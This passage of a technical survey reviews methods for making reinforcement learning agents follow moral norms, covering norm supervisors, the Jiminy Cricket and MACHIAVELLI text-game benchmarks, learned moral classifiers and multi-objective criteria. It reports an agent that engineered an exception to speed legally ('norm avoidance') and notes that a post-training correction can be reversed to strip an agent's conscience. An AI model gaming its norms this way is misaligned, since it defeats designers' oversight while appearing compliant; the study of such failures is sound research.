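The second half of the proof guarantees only a local optimum, so a better policy may exist that requires changes in several states at once. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two problems small enough that they could compare its results with every possible policy. In a problem with four states, it found the best permissible policy for both rules they tried. In a grid world with six states, it got stuck on worse policies both times. Occasionally choosing a random permissible action helped it escape. For a rule that required the robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting. Each calculation took less than a fifth of a second, but the low success rate with only six states suggests that the algorithm may do poorly in a maze like Pac-Man's.

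### Norms that people dispute

In all these methods, someone decides in advance when each norm applies. Alcaraz's thesis considers the case where several parties disagree about the exceptions. Its title comes from comparing the learning agent to Pinocchio, who chases rewards, and the supervisor to Jiminy Cricket, his conscience.

The designer supplies the norms and builds a model, or *avatar*, of each interested party, containing arguments for and against applying a norm. In one of Alcaraz's examples, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road near an almost empty car park, and a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar contains an argument for an exception: the vehicle is a taxi, and taxis need to pick people up. The law enforcement avatar contains the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby. No other argument defeats this one, so the exception fails,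 the norm applies, and the taxi receives −1 for a violation.

The agent keeps separate scores for expected violations and expected reward, and ranks violations first. In another example, a customer is waiting near a car park in a 50 km/h zone:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
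| Drive to the car park at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent discards the two actions that involve a violation and drives at 50 km/h, which has the higher reward of the other two. Because the avatars evaluate actions only during training, the company can remove them before the taxi goes into service, which protects any trade secrets they contain. After an accident, investigators can reconnect them to find out which norms applied at the time.

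Writing every exception by hand is laborious, so the pipeline includes an algorithm, ARIA, that extracts exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour. For the taxi tests, though, Alcaraz specified both the norms and the exceptions directly. The taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger on a 10-by-10 grid without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping illegally. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, it earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. It also obeyed when a simulated operator switched the speed limit back on at random. A version of the agent that was allowed one violation cut across a square of pavement to earn more points. Alcaraz did not test an agent without norms, so the effect of compliance on the score is unknown.

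A second version of the task had a more worrying result. Speeding was permissible if the taxi had a passenger and it was evening, since the passenger would then be late. The agent lost no points by waiting while the taxi was empty, and it learned to delay the pickup until evening so that it could drive fast. It earned the highest possible score, 140.5, without any violations. Driving fast halves the loss of one point per step, and the score is consistent with a nine-step trip, so the agent created the emergency to save only about 4.5 points.

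Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes ways of limiting it. The agent's own choices create the exception, and Neufeld's supervisor does not punish this kind of conflict. Each exception a designer adds may give the agent another way to avoid a norm. Counting violations cannot detect the problem, because the agent never breaks a norm that is in force.

### Where the rules run out

Explicit rules make judgments easy to explain. Neufeld's supervisor can list each step of its proof from "move right" to "not benevolent", while a weighted reward gives only a number. A designer who disagrees with a step can edit it. When Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat the ghost in the small maze, the retrained agents' results exactly matched those of the agent without norms. But the proof shows only why an action breaks a norm, not why the agent took it. The supervisor can show that the penalised agent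 broke a norm each time it ate one of its 142 ghosts, but the cause lies somewhere in the agent's learned scores.

The rules also do not cover cases that their writers did not foresee. Neufeld's agent receives a penalty only if the prover can derive a prohibition, so anything the norms do not mention counts as compliant. The larger maze introduced an orange ghost, and Neufeld had to add a norm stating that eating it also counts as eating a person. Without that norm, a "benevolent" Pac-Man could have eaten orange ghosts freely. It could also have cornered ghosts for no reason, because the norms define benevolence only as not eating people. A constraint learned from demonstrations might have covered the orange ghost without anyone mentioning it, provided its features ignored colour.

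## A learned judge of right and wrong in the Jiminy Cricket games

Neufeld could deal with the orange ghost by adding one norm because there are few ways to do harm in Pac-Man. In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open window" or "give lunch to troll". Nobody can list all the harmful commands in advance. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) calls moral grid worlds overly simplistic, since philosophers hardly debate whether stepping on babies is permissible. It recommends text games because language can describe a much wider range of moral situations.

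Text adventures are also harder to play than Pac-Man, which offers only a handful of directions to choose from. *Zork I* allows about 10¹⁴ commands at each step, according to *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Most of these commands are nonsense. Rewards are sparse, so an agent may need a long chain of correct commands before it earns any points.

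A designer who cannot write the rules can instead use a learned judge, a language model trained on many examples of people's moral judgements. The judge can rate a command that no rule mentions.

### Twenty-five annotated games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark built from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. Players earn points for solving puzzles and advancing the story, whatever harm they do. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. One scene rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives no reward for helping an old man.

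A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code, marking every line where something morally significant happens. Each annotation records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Trespassing scores 1, theft 2 and murder 3. The annotations don't depend on circumstances, so a murder counts as bad even if the player has a reason that might outweigh it.

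The benchmark's immorality score adds up the degrees of all harms to others in one run, so three trespasses count as much as one murder. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the annotations only for testing, because designers could rarely get such detailed human feedback for training.

When two student annotators independently labelled 42 scenes, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact degree 95% of the time. But when Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed trained crowdworkers 210 annotated scenes, along with the 15 preceding turns of play, the workers matched the good or bad label 67% of the time and the full label only 24% of the time. Context may explain some of this gap, since the workers judged each act within its story and the students judged it alone. A low immorality score therefore shows that an agent follows the students' rulebook, which other people would apply differently.

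### Subtracting a penalty from a command

Hendrycks and colleagues started from an existing agent, CALM, in which a language model trained on transcripts of people playing other text games proposes a short list of plausible commands. A second network gives each command an action score, Q. The agent then chooses a command at random with probability proportional to e^Q, so it usually picks one with a high score.

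They added a moral classifier, a language model called RoBERTa that they had trained on short everyday scenarios labelled as right or wrong. The program turns each candidate command into a sentence, such as "I take lunch.", and the classifier returns an immorality rating. If the rating is above a threshold, the program subtracts a fixed penalty from the command's action score:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k · 1[f(a) > τ]

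Here c is the recent text of the game, a is the command and f(a) is its immorality rating. The bracket equals 1 if the rating is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set k to 10 and τ to 0.39.

Suppose the agent is standing in a stranger's kitchen with three candidate commands:

| Command | Action score | Immorality rating | Probability before | Adjusted score | Probability after |
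|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take lunch | 3 | 0.70 | 67% | −7 | 0.01% |
| Open door | 2 | 0.20 | 24% | 2 | 73% |
| Go north | 1 | 0.05 | 9% | 1 | 27% |

The penalty almost bans theft, reducing its chance from two in three to about one in 11,000. A smaller penalty would only discourage it. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) uses a weight of 2 in the same games to steer agents towards personality traits such as openness, and with that weight the agent in the kitchen would still steal 21% of the time.

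The threshold prevents small differences in the ratings from affecting the choice between harmless commands. If the program subtracted ten times the rating instead, "open door" would fall to 0 and "go north" to 0.5, so the agent would prefer the less useful command because of a meaningless difference in ratings. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, it lowered game completion and raised immorality compared with the threshold.

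This method takes 10 points off each flagged command but, unlike a shield, never removes one. If the classifier flags every candidate, the probabilities therefore stay the same. The classifier receives only the command, without the scene, so it gives "I take lunch." the same rating whether the lunch belongs to the player or to a stranger.

Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, criticise the penalty as short-sighted because it depends only on the immediate action. For example, a rude remark now might prevent a death later. Alcaraz raised the same kind of case against supervisors that filter actions. Li and colleagues instead use constrained optimisation, with a network that estimates how much immorality will follow from each action. However, they train this network on the human annotations, so their method still requires the detailed feedback that the classifier was supposed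 to replace.

### The classifier and the oracle

Hendrycks and colleagues trained agents for up to 15,000 steps from five starting points in each game, so that the agents would also encounter later scenes. To separate the quality of the judge from that of the method, they also tested an "oracle", which applies the same penalty but uses the human annotations instead of the classifier's output.

| Agent | Immorality per run | Game completion |
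|---|---|---|
| No moral judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty from the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty from the oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39%, with lower scores in 22 of the 25 games. The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, but its tables do not support these figures. The 64% seems to come from reversing the comparison, since the unshaped agent's score is about 65% higher than the shaped agent's.

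The oracle reduced immorality by 96%, so the penalty works well when the judge is right. The weak part was the classifier, which answered only 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of commonsense morality. Given one immoral and one acceptable command from the games, it rated the immoral one as worse 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

At a threshold of 0.39, the classifier flags 10% of acceptable commands. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are immoral, it flags 98 acceptable ones and at most 20 immoral ones. These false alarms seem to have hurt the agent's play very little, probably because other useful commands were usually available. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the threshold using annotated commands from the walkthroughs, so the classifier agent was not entirely independent of the test labels.

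The classifier also reduced immoral behaviour throughout training, because it was ready before the agent's first move.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after each immoral action. With the oracle as judge, this left an immorality score of 1.26, far above the 0.13 reached by adjusting action scores. The difference may be due more to the sizes of the penalties than to the methods, since subtracting 10 from an action's score nearly bans it, while 0.5 may be too small an ethical weight. An advantage of changing the reward is that the judge can take an action's consequences into account.

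Compliance reduced completion by only 0.04 percentage points with the classifier and 0.16 with the oracle. But these agents completed less than 4% of the games, so they rarely reached puzzles that require harm. The expert walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts and still have an average immorality score of 14.12. An agent that could play to the end would probably lose many more points by refusing to do harm.

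### Changing which commands the agent considers

Ammanabrolu and colleagues used the judge one stage earlier, when training the model that proposes commands. Their judge, Delphi, has 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements about everyday situations. Delphi is too large to run at every step of a game, so they used it beforehand to rate the proposing model's training transcripts. It rated each command together with the surrounding text.

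Each example counts in proportion to 1 minus Delphi's estimate of the probability that the command is bad. A command rated 90% likely to be bad therefore has a tenth of the influence of one rated certainly acceptable. The model that proposes commands, which is about 100 times smaller than Delphi, learns to suggest fewer harmful ones. The resulting agent, GALAD, then learns from the game's points alone, without a penalty on its action scores.

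Because the crowdworkers had disagreed with the finer labels, Ammanabrolu and colleagues ignored severity when they measured harm. They also counted harm to the agent itself, so their scores are not comparable with those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Agent | Harm | Game completion |
|---|---|---|
| No moral judge | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Penalty from the RoBERTa classifier | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
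| GALAD trained to prefer bad commands | 2.20 | 3.49% |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report 25% less harm than with the RoBERTa penalty, but this refers to harm per percentage point of completion. Harm itself fell by 15%. The last row shows an agent trained to prefer what Delphi considers bad. It completed less of the games than GALAD, so harmful commands did not seem to help at this level of play.

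Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's training data and the games' annotations lean heavily towards Western norms. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* proposes an agent that learns one person's values from a small amount of that person's feedback.

The studies of 2021 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, both for their judges and for their agents' poor play. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models play the same 25 games directly. GPT-5 made 37.8% progress without hints and 70.0% with the original hint booklets. These figures are not directly comparable with the completion rates above, because *TextQuests* measured progress by story checkpoints instead of points and allowed 500 steps per run instead of 100.

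These models had no moral judge, and their instructions were to finish the game. Without hints, GPT-5 averaged a harm score of 17.2 per game. When Phan and colleagues extended the runs to 800 steps, its progress rose by only 3.4 percentage points, but its harm score rose to 26.2. Like the earlier agents, it kept doing harm after it had nearly stopped advancing.

### Five kinds of right and wrong

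A single immorality rating can't show that stealing from a stranger and betraying a friend are different kinds of wrong. *Patronus* (Sagar, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, separates them using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five pairs of virtues and vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation.

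The agent, MFT Patronus, adjusts its action scores during training, as the earlier agents did. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) instead makes the correction after training, in a different collection of text games. Sagar had a language model, Qwen3-14B, label the annotated events in five of the Jiminy Cricket games. For each foundation, an event receives −1 for the vice, 1 for the virtue or 0 for neither. The program then subtracts this penalty from the action score:

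penalty = 10 × Σ wᵢ (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

The sum runs over the five foundations, and wᵢ is the weight of foundation i. Each vice or virtue counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The formula therefore rewards praiseworthy acts and penalizes bad ones. Sagar took the weights for three political profiles from the average questionnaire answers of American liberals, moderates and conservatives.

| Foundation | Liberal weight | Moderate weight | Conservative weight | Equal weight |
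|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.262 | 0.237 | 0.195 | 0.2 |
| Fairness | 0.273 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.2 |
| Loyalty | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.2 |
| Authority | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.215 | 0.2 |
| Sanctity | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.190 | 0.2 |

Because the weights add up to 1, each vice has a much smaller penalty than in the original method. With equal weights, a command that involves only harm loses 2 points instead of 10, and a theft labelled as both harm and cheating loses 4. This agent might steal the lunch fairly often if the theft earned enough points.

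Sagar trained the agents for up to 10,000 steps in each experiment and counted how many vices they accumulated for each percentage point of completion.

| Agent | Game completion | Vices per point of completion |
|---|---|---|
| No moral judge | 6.55% | 0.09 |
| Penalty from the RoBERTa classifier | 5.00% | 0.10 |
| Patronus, equal weights | 6.29% | 0.03 |
| Patronus, liberal | 6.43% | 0.03 |
| Patronus, moderate | 6.35% | 0.03 |
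| Patronus, conservative | 5.82% | 0.04 |

Patronus with equal weights reduced vices by about two thirds compared with the unshaped agent and lowered completion by 0.26 percentage points. It also did much better than the classifier, but that comparison is unfair because Patronus is a kind of oracle. It looks up the same labels that Sagar uses to score it, while the classifier has to judge each command from its wording. A fairer comparison would be with the original oracle, which is not included.

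The classifier also did better in the tables by Hendrycks and colleagues, where it reduced immorality by 16% in these five games and slightly raised completion. In Sagar's runs, it seems to have reduced the total number of vices somewhat, but the agent completed less of the games, so its vices per point of completion rose slightly. Shorter training may explain some of the drop in completion, but chance probably contributed too.

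The evidence that the profiles change behaviour as intended is weak. The liberal agent, which gives harm the most weight, did accumulate the least harm, scoring 0.79 against 0.83 for the moderate agent and 0.88 for the conservative agent. But the moderate agent cheated least, although the liberal profile gives cheating more weight. The conservative weights are also nearly equal, yet the conservative agent completed 0.47 percentage points less of the games than the agent with equal weights. Since agents with such similar weights can differ by this much, the smaller differences between the other agents are little evidence that their profiles had an effect.

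### Credit that cancels harm

The formula adds up all the foundations, so a virtue in one can cancel a vice in another. Suppose the player injures a guard to free a companion, and the labels record harm and loyalty. The liberal agent's penalty is 10 × (0.262 − 0.173) = 0.89, and the moderate agent's is 0.52. With equal weights, the penalty is zero. For the conservative agent it is 10 × (0.195 − 0.202) = −0.07, so the agent gets a small bonus for injuring the guard.

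If the player is also obeying a captain's order and the labels include credit for obeying authority, even the liberal agent gains 0.85 points. This is the same weakness that made trespassing worthwhile when the only bin was in a private garden. A designer could remove it by giving credit only to player commands with no vice label.

Such cases are probably rare in these games, because only 52 of the 767 labels that Qwen3-14B assigned were virtues. A virtuous command also cannot offset a later immoral one, because the formula is applied to each command separately. But Sagar's overall measure, "moral balance", subtracts all vices from all virtues, so an agent could commit a murder and still have a positive balance if it had done enough small favours.

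The labels are a bigger problem. Sagar ran the labelling three times and took the majority answer. Agreement between the runs was high, with coefficients from 0.85 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But this doesn't show that the labels were accurate, because the model could repeat the same mistake in every run. Sagar then checked 150 labels alone. He fully agreed with 70.7% of them and considered 19.3% entirely wrong.

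One labelling error directly affected the results. The game *Enchanter* warns players who try to walk into a dangerous area and keeps them where they are. Qwen3-14B labelled this as care, although the player has done nothing caring. A moderate agent gains 2.37 points on its action score for such a command, which rewards it for trying to walk into danger again. The moderate agent had the highest care score, 2.65, compared with 2.07 for the liberal agent, even though the liberal profile gives care more weight. Without *Enchanter*, no profile's care score is above 0.003.

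Nearly all the virtue credited to Patronus, and its positive moral balance, therefore come from a labelling mistake. The reduction in vices is more reliable, because vices still fall by about two thirds without *Enchanter*. The mistake could not be detected from the scores, since they came from the same labels that steered the agent. Sagar traced the moderate agent's jump in care by reading the logs.

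## Correcting trained agents in the MACHIAVELLI games

The agents in the Jiminy Cricket games had a moral judge from the start of their training. But a designer may receive an agent already trained to score points, and retraining it may be too slow or expensive. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, by Dena Mujtaba and colleagues at the software company Kitware, tests whether a designer can correct such an agent's choices after training. The paper came out in November 2025 and appeared in the AAAI conference's 2026 proceedings.

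The tests use the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios. The player picks each action from a short menu, so unlike in *Zork I*, every option makes sense. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that each choice leads to one fixed next scene, whose labels determine how the choice counts.

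In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and other supplies and leave him alive. The first option scores 1 for both killing and physical harm. The second scores 0 for killing and 0.3 for physical harm. Other labels include deception, manipulation, stealing, spying, trespassing and unfairness.

### Counting harm against a random player

Points are a percentage of the total available in each game. The benchmark measures harm in three ways:

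- *Violations* are scenes in which the player breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against lying.
- *Disutility* counts scenes in which the player lowers other characters' well-being.
- *Power* adds up the player's physical impact, money, social influence and effect on others' well-being.

Power is the least convincing of these measures of wrongdoing, because an honest character who takes a well-paid job also gains power. The violation count doesn't reflect severity, so a white lie counts as much as a murder.

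Raw counts are hard to compare across games because a long war story offers far more chances to do harm than a short romance. The benchmark therefore divides each count by the average for an agent that chooses at random in the same game, and multiplies by 100. Suppose an agent commits 20 violations in a war story where random choices lead to 40, and 6 in a romance where they lead to 3. Its scores are 50 and 200, with an average of 125. Its raw total of 26 is well below the random agent's 43, which would obscure the fact that it committed twice as many violations as the random agent in the romance.

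A score of 100 is a low standard, since it means the agent does as much harm as a player who picks options at random. The scores are also unstable for rare violations. If random players trespass once in every two runs, an agent that trespasses three times in a run scores 600.

### The agent with an artificial conscience

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, summarises the benchmark's first results. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between reaching their goals and behaving ethically.

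Pan and colleagues also built an agent with an *artificial conscience*, using policy shaping during training as Hendrycks and colleagues had in the Jiminy Cricket games. A language model rates each option for immorality, disutility and power, each with its own threshold and penalty. In the version that Mujtaba and colleagues trained, the penalties were 1 or 2 points, compared with 10 in the Jiminy Cricket games.

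Mujtaba and colleagues trained both kinds of agent again for ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, chosen because they cover the moral attributes best. Each game had its own agents, which trained for 50,000 steps. The conscience reduced violations from 162 to 106 and power from 164 to 106, while points fell only from 29.7 to 27.7, or about 7%.

### Mixing two sets of probabilities

The new method leaves the agent trained for points unchanged and adds a separate classifier for each attribute. Mujtaba and colleagues trained these classifiers on scenarios from the benchmark's training games, not its test games. Each classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model. It reads a scene and one option, then returns a score for how likely the option is to involve, say, killing. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95% and −3 about 5%.

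During play, the program first turns the trained agent's action scores into probabilities proportional to e^score, as in the Jiminy Cricket games. This step is called *softmax*. The program then does the same with the classifier's scores, after reversing their sign so that the option least likely to involve killing gets the highest probability. Finally, it mixes the two:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

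Here π(a) is the probability that the corrected agent chooses option a, and α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer picks. When α is 0, the probabilities come only from the trained agent, and when α is 1, they come only from the classifier.

Suppose the scene with the wounded man had a third option, to bandage his wound, and the scores were as follows:

| Option | Action score | Killing score | Agent alone | Classifier alone | Mix at α = 0.2 | Mix at α = 0.8 |
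|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap his neck | 4 | 3 | 70.5% | 0.2% | 56.5% | 14.3% |
| Take his supplies | 3 | −1 | 25.9% | 11.9% | 23.1% | 14.7% |
| Bandage his wound | 1 | −3 | 3.5% | 87.9% | 20.4% | 71.0% |

The mix is equivalent to picking either the classifier or the trained agent at random to make each choice. At α = 0.2, the classifier makes one choice in five on average, so the corrected agent still murders at least 80% as often as before in this scene, however high a probability the classifier assigns to an option being murder. At α = 0.5, it murders at least half as often as before.

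This makes the correction much weaker than a shield, which would remove the option, and also weaker than adjusting the action scores. If the program subtracted the killing scores from the action scores before applying softmax, the probability of snapping the man's neck would fall to 2.4%.

### Fewer violations, far fewer points

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the correction for one attribute at a time and averaged the totals over the resulting agents. The oracle in the last row picks options using the benchmark's own labels, also for one attribute at a time.

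| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Corrected, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Corrected, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Corrected, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| Corrected, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

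At α = 0.5, the correction lowers violations by 62 and power by 67. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method is more ethical than training with a conscience. That is true of the totals, but the corrected agent commits only 5.6 fewer violations on this scale than the agent with a conscience, and it earns 12 fewer points. The agent with a conscience keeps 89% of the points that training added over random play, while the corrected agent keeps 20%.

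The trade-off curve is steep at first and then flattens. Moving from 0 to 0.2 removes 56 violations and 10.5 points. Moving from 0.2 to 1 removes only another 11 violations but eliminates the rest of the agent's lead over random play.

Much of that first drop seems to have little to do with morality. Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the sign, so that the classifiers steered the agent *towards* violations:

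| α | Violations, steered away | Violations, steered towards | Deception, steered away | Deception, steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 106.0 | 107.8 | 92.5 | 111.5 |
| 0.4 | 101.8 | 109.3 | 84.5 | 128.5 |
| 0.6 | 99.0 | 109.8 | 78.3 | 137.4 |
| 0.8 | 96.4 | 109.8 | 70.6 | 158.8 |

The unmodified agent has a violation score of 162. Steering it towards violations at α = 0.2 lowered the score by 54, and steering it away lowered it by 56. Apparently, anything that disrupts the agent's play brings its total close to the random agent's level, and the direction of steering accounts for only about 2 of the 56 points. Mujtaba and colleagues did not test the obvious control, an agent that makes one choice in five at random.

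A few unusual games may explain why any disruption helps. The unmodified agent's average for trespassing is 197, with a standard deviation of 325 across the ten games. One game with a score of about 1,120 and nine with scores of about 94 would produce these figures. Mujtaba and colleagues mention that agents can get into loops between scenes, which changes the length of a run. An agent that repeats a harmful loop would accumulate violations quickly, and a few choices by the classifier could break the loop, whichever way it steered the agent. This is speculative, and the improvement across the ten games was statistically significant for most attributes, though not for trespassing, stealing, spying or money.

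The direction of steering matters much more for the attribute the designer targets. At α = 0.8, deception scores 71 when the classifier steers the agent away from it and 159 when the classifier steers the agent towards it. Killing scores 74 and 144. The classifiers therefore control specific behaviours, although the totals overstate their benefit.

### Lying instead of killing

Correcting an agent for one attribute also changes others. Mujtaba and colleagues compared agents corrected for different attributes and found that killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and the power measures tended to rise and fall together. Some of this follows from the definitions, because every killing also counts as physical harm. Deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction from killing, probably because the menus often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. An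 agent that avoids killing a guard, for example, may lie to him instead.

This improvement does not show up in the total number of violations, because the benchmark counts a scene with a lie and a scene with a murder as one violation each. This may partly explain why even the oracle, which has perfect information about one attribute, only lowers the total to 82. Its killing score is 30 when it targets killing. A designer who considers murder worse than lying would have to look at the separate attributes, or weight them by severity as the Jiminy Cricket benchmark does.

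A correction for killing alone also does not stop the agent from taking a wounded man's water. The designer can add more classifiers, but the program averages their probabilities, so each one has less influence on the decision. With α = 0.5, each classifier has a weight of 0.25 when there are two attributes and 0.05 when there are ten. A correction for a whole moral code would therefore be weak unless several classifiers favoured the same option.

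The experiments with two attributes fit this pattern. At α = 0.5, correcting for deception alone lowers the deception score to 79, while correcting for deception and non-physical harm together leaves it at 88. The score for non-physical harm is 89 when it is the only target and 98 when deception is a target too. Comparing the conscience-trained agent with agents corrected for a single attribute puts it at a disadvantage, because it has to avoid every kind of harm and each of them avoids only one.

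### False alarms and hidden consequences

The classifiers recognise about 90% of the violations, and their average accuracy is 89%. These figures can mislead because violations are rare. For killing, there are roughly 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. The classifier finds 94% of the killings, but its other scores imply that only about one in nine options it flags involves killing. For unfairness, the figure is about one in 75.

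Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider a missed violation worse and say false alarms carry less risk in these games. But a false alarm can steer the agent away from a harmless option that would have earned points, or make a harmful one look better by comparison. The unfairness results suggest that accuracy matters. With full control, the unfairness classifier lowers the score only to 90, while the oracle lowers it to 23. The killing classifier comes much closer to the oracle, at 50 compared with 30.

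The formula causes another problem even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a menu offers "open the window", with a killing score of −4, and "greet the guard", with −6. The probability of killing is below 2% for both, so a sensible correction would leave the choice to the trained agent. But softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the classifier gives "greet the guard" a probability of 88%. Nearly all options in these games involve no killing, so the classifier usually interferes when there is no killing to prevent.

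This probably explains a good part of the lost points. A threshold like the one Hendrycks and colleagues used could prevent this interference. If no option had more than, say, a 10% probability of killing, the program would set α to zero for that choice.

Even better classifiers would miss some harms, because an option's wording may not reveal its consequences. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model, as a detector of misbehaviour on 44 benchmarks. When they examined its confident disagreements with the official answers, they found that the MACHIAVELLI labels record the consequence of the chosen option, which was missing from the text shown to Jev. If "open the cellar door" leads to a falling beam killing a servant, no classifier could reliably predict the death from those words. It is also doubtful that a player who could not have foreseen the death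 did anything wrong.

### The agent's old preferences

The correction is convenient. Training an agent takes several hours per game, but the classifiers work across games, and a designer can change α or switch attributes without retraining anything. This is useful when different users want different moral values. However, the correction requires access to the agent's action scores or probabilities.

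The trained agent still ranks the harmful option first, and its scores for earlier choices are based on the same preference. An agent may have learned to enter a duel because killing the opponent earns points. If the classifier prevents the killing, the agent has already taken the risk of the duel and is now in a scene it may rarely have visited in training. An agent with a conscience can learn during training to skip the duel and earn points elsewhere. Neufeld's Pac-Man showed the same difference in the small maze.

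If the correction mainly needed an agent with better preferences, it should work well on one trained with a conscience. Mujtaba and colleagues tried this combination:

| Conscience-trained agent | Points | Violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.7 | 105.7 | 102.3 | 98.4 |
| Corrected, α = 0.2 | 18.3 | 104.0 | 89.9 | 98.4 |
| Corrected, α = 0.8 | 13.3 | 96.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 |

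At a correction strength of α = 0.2, the agent loses a third of its points, but its violations hardly change. Stronger corrections reduce killing and deception, but they leave little difference between agents trained with and without a conscience. At α = 0.8, the two have the same violation score and almost the same points, because the classifier makes four fifths of the choices. Trespassing and stealing are lowest at α = 0.6 and rise slightly with stronger correction.

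The same technique can also undo the effects of training an agent with a conscience. With the sign reversed and α = 0.8, the conscience-trained agent's deception score rises from 98 to 162, above the 142 of the agent trained only for points. Its killing score rises from 102 to 163. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a designer may need to reverse a moral value that someone specified wrongly. But anyone who can change the sign and α could do the same, so a conscience acquired in training offers little protection unless the designer also controls who can alter the agent's choices.

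## Counting violations episode by episode in Craftax

Suppose two agents each play ten episodes of a survival game, where an *episode* is one run of the game from start to finish. Both score 30 points in every episode. One kills one harmless creature per episode, while the other kills ten in one episode and none in the other nine. Both average 30 points and one violation per episode, so average scores like those for the MACHIAVELLI games would not show the difference.

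A designer who cares about the difference needs a *utility function*, a rule that turns points and violations into one number, and has to decide when to apply it. Suppose points count only if there is at most one violation. Under *scalarised expected returns* (SER), the designer averages over the episodes first and then applies the rule. Both agents average 30 points and one violation, so both get 30. Under *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), the designer applies the rule to each episode and then averages. The agent that kills one creature per episode still gets 30, but the other agent gets nothing for its disastrous episode, so it averages 27.

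| Criterion | One killing in every episode | Ten killings in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with ethical weight w | 30 − w | 30 − w |
| SER, one killing tolerated | 30 | 30 |
| ESR, one killing tolerated | 30 | 27 |
| ESR, no killing tolerated | 0 | 27 |

The weighted sum gives both agents the same score at every weight, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The order of adding and averaging doesn't matter, so SER and ESR give the same result.

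The last row is less intuitive. If the designer tolerates no killing at all, ESR gives the higher score to the agent that kills ten creatures in one episode, since its other nine episodes involve no killing. Judging each episode separately penalises concentrated harm only if the utility function is lenient towards small amounts of harm.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an early statement of the distinction, with an example in which the policy with the higher average return on both objectives has a utility of zero in every episode. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain when each criterion fits. A company that processes many videos every day cares about average speed and power use, so SER fits. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about the outcome of that treatment, so ESR fits. They add that one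 problem can involve several timescales. A toxic substance can harm a worker through a single large dose, a month's total or years of low exposure, and each criterion covers only one of these.

### What a single reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that choosing better weights does not always solve this problem. When a designer orders all policies by several expected returns, a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce that order only if it is equivalent to ordering them by a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from a few degenerate cases, this rules out strict rankings of objectives and rules such as "maximise points, provided that average safety reaches a threshold".

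A designer might want the tenth violation in an episode to lower the return by more than the first did. Skalse and Abate's second theorem shows that, with a discount of at least 0.5, no new reward can change an existing reward's returns for individual episodes in this way. A new reward can only rescale those returns or shift them all by a constant.

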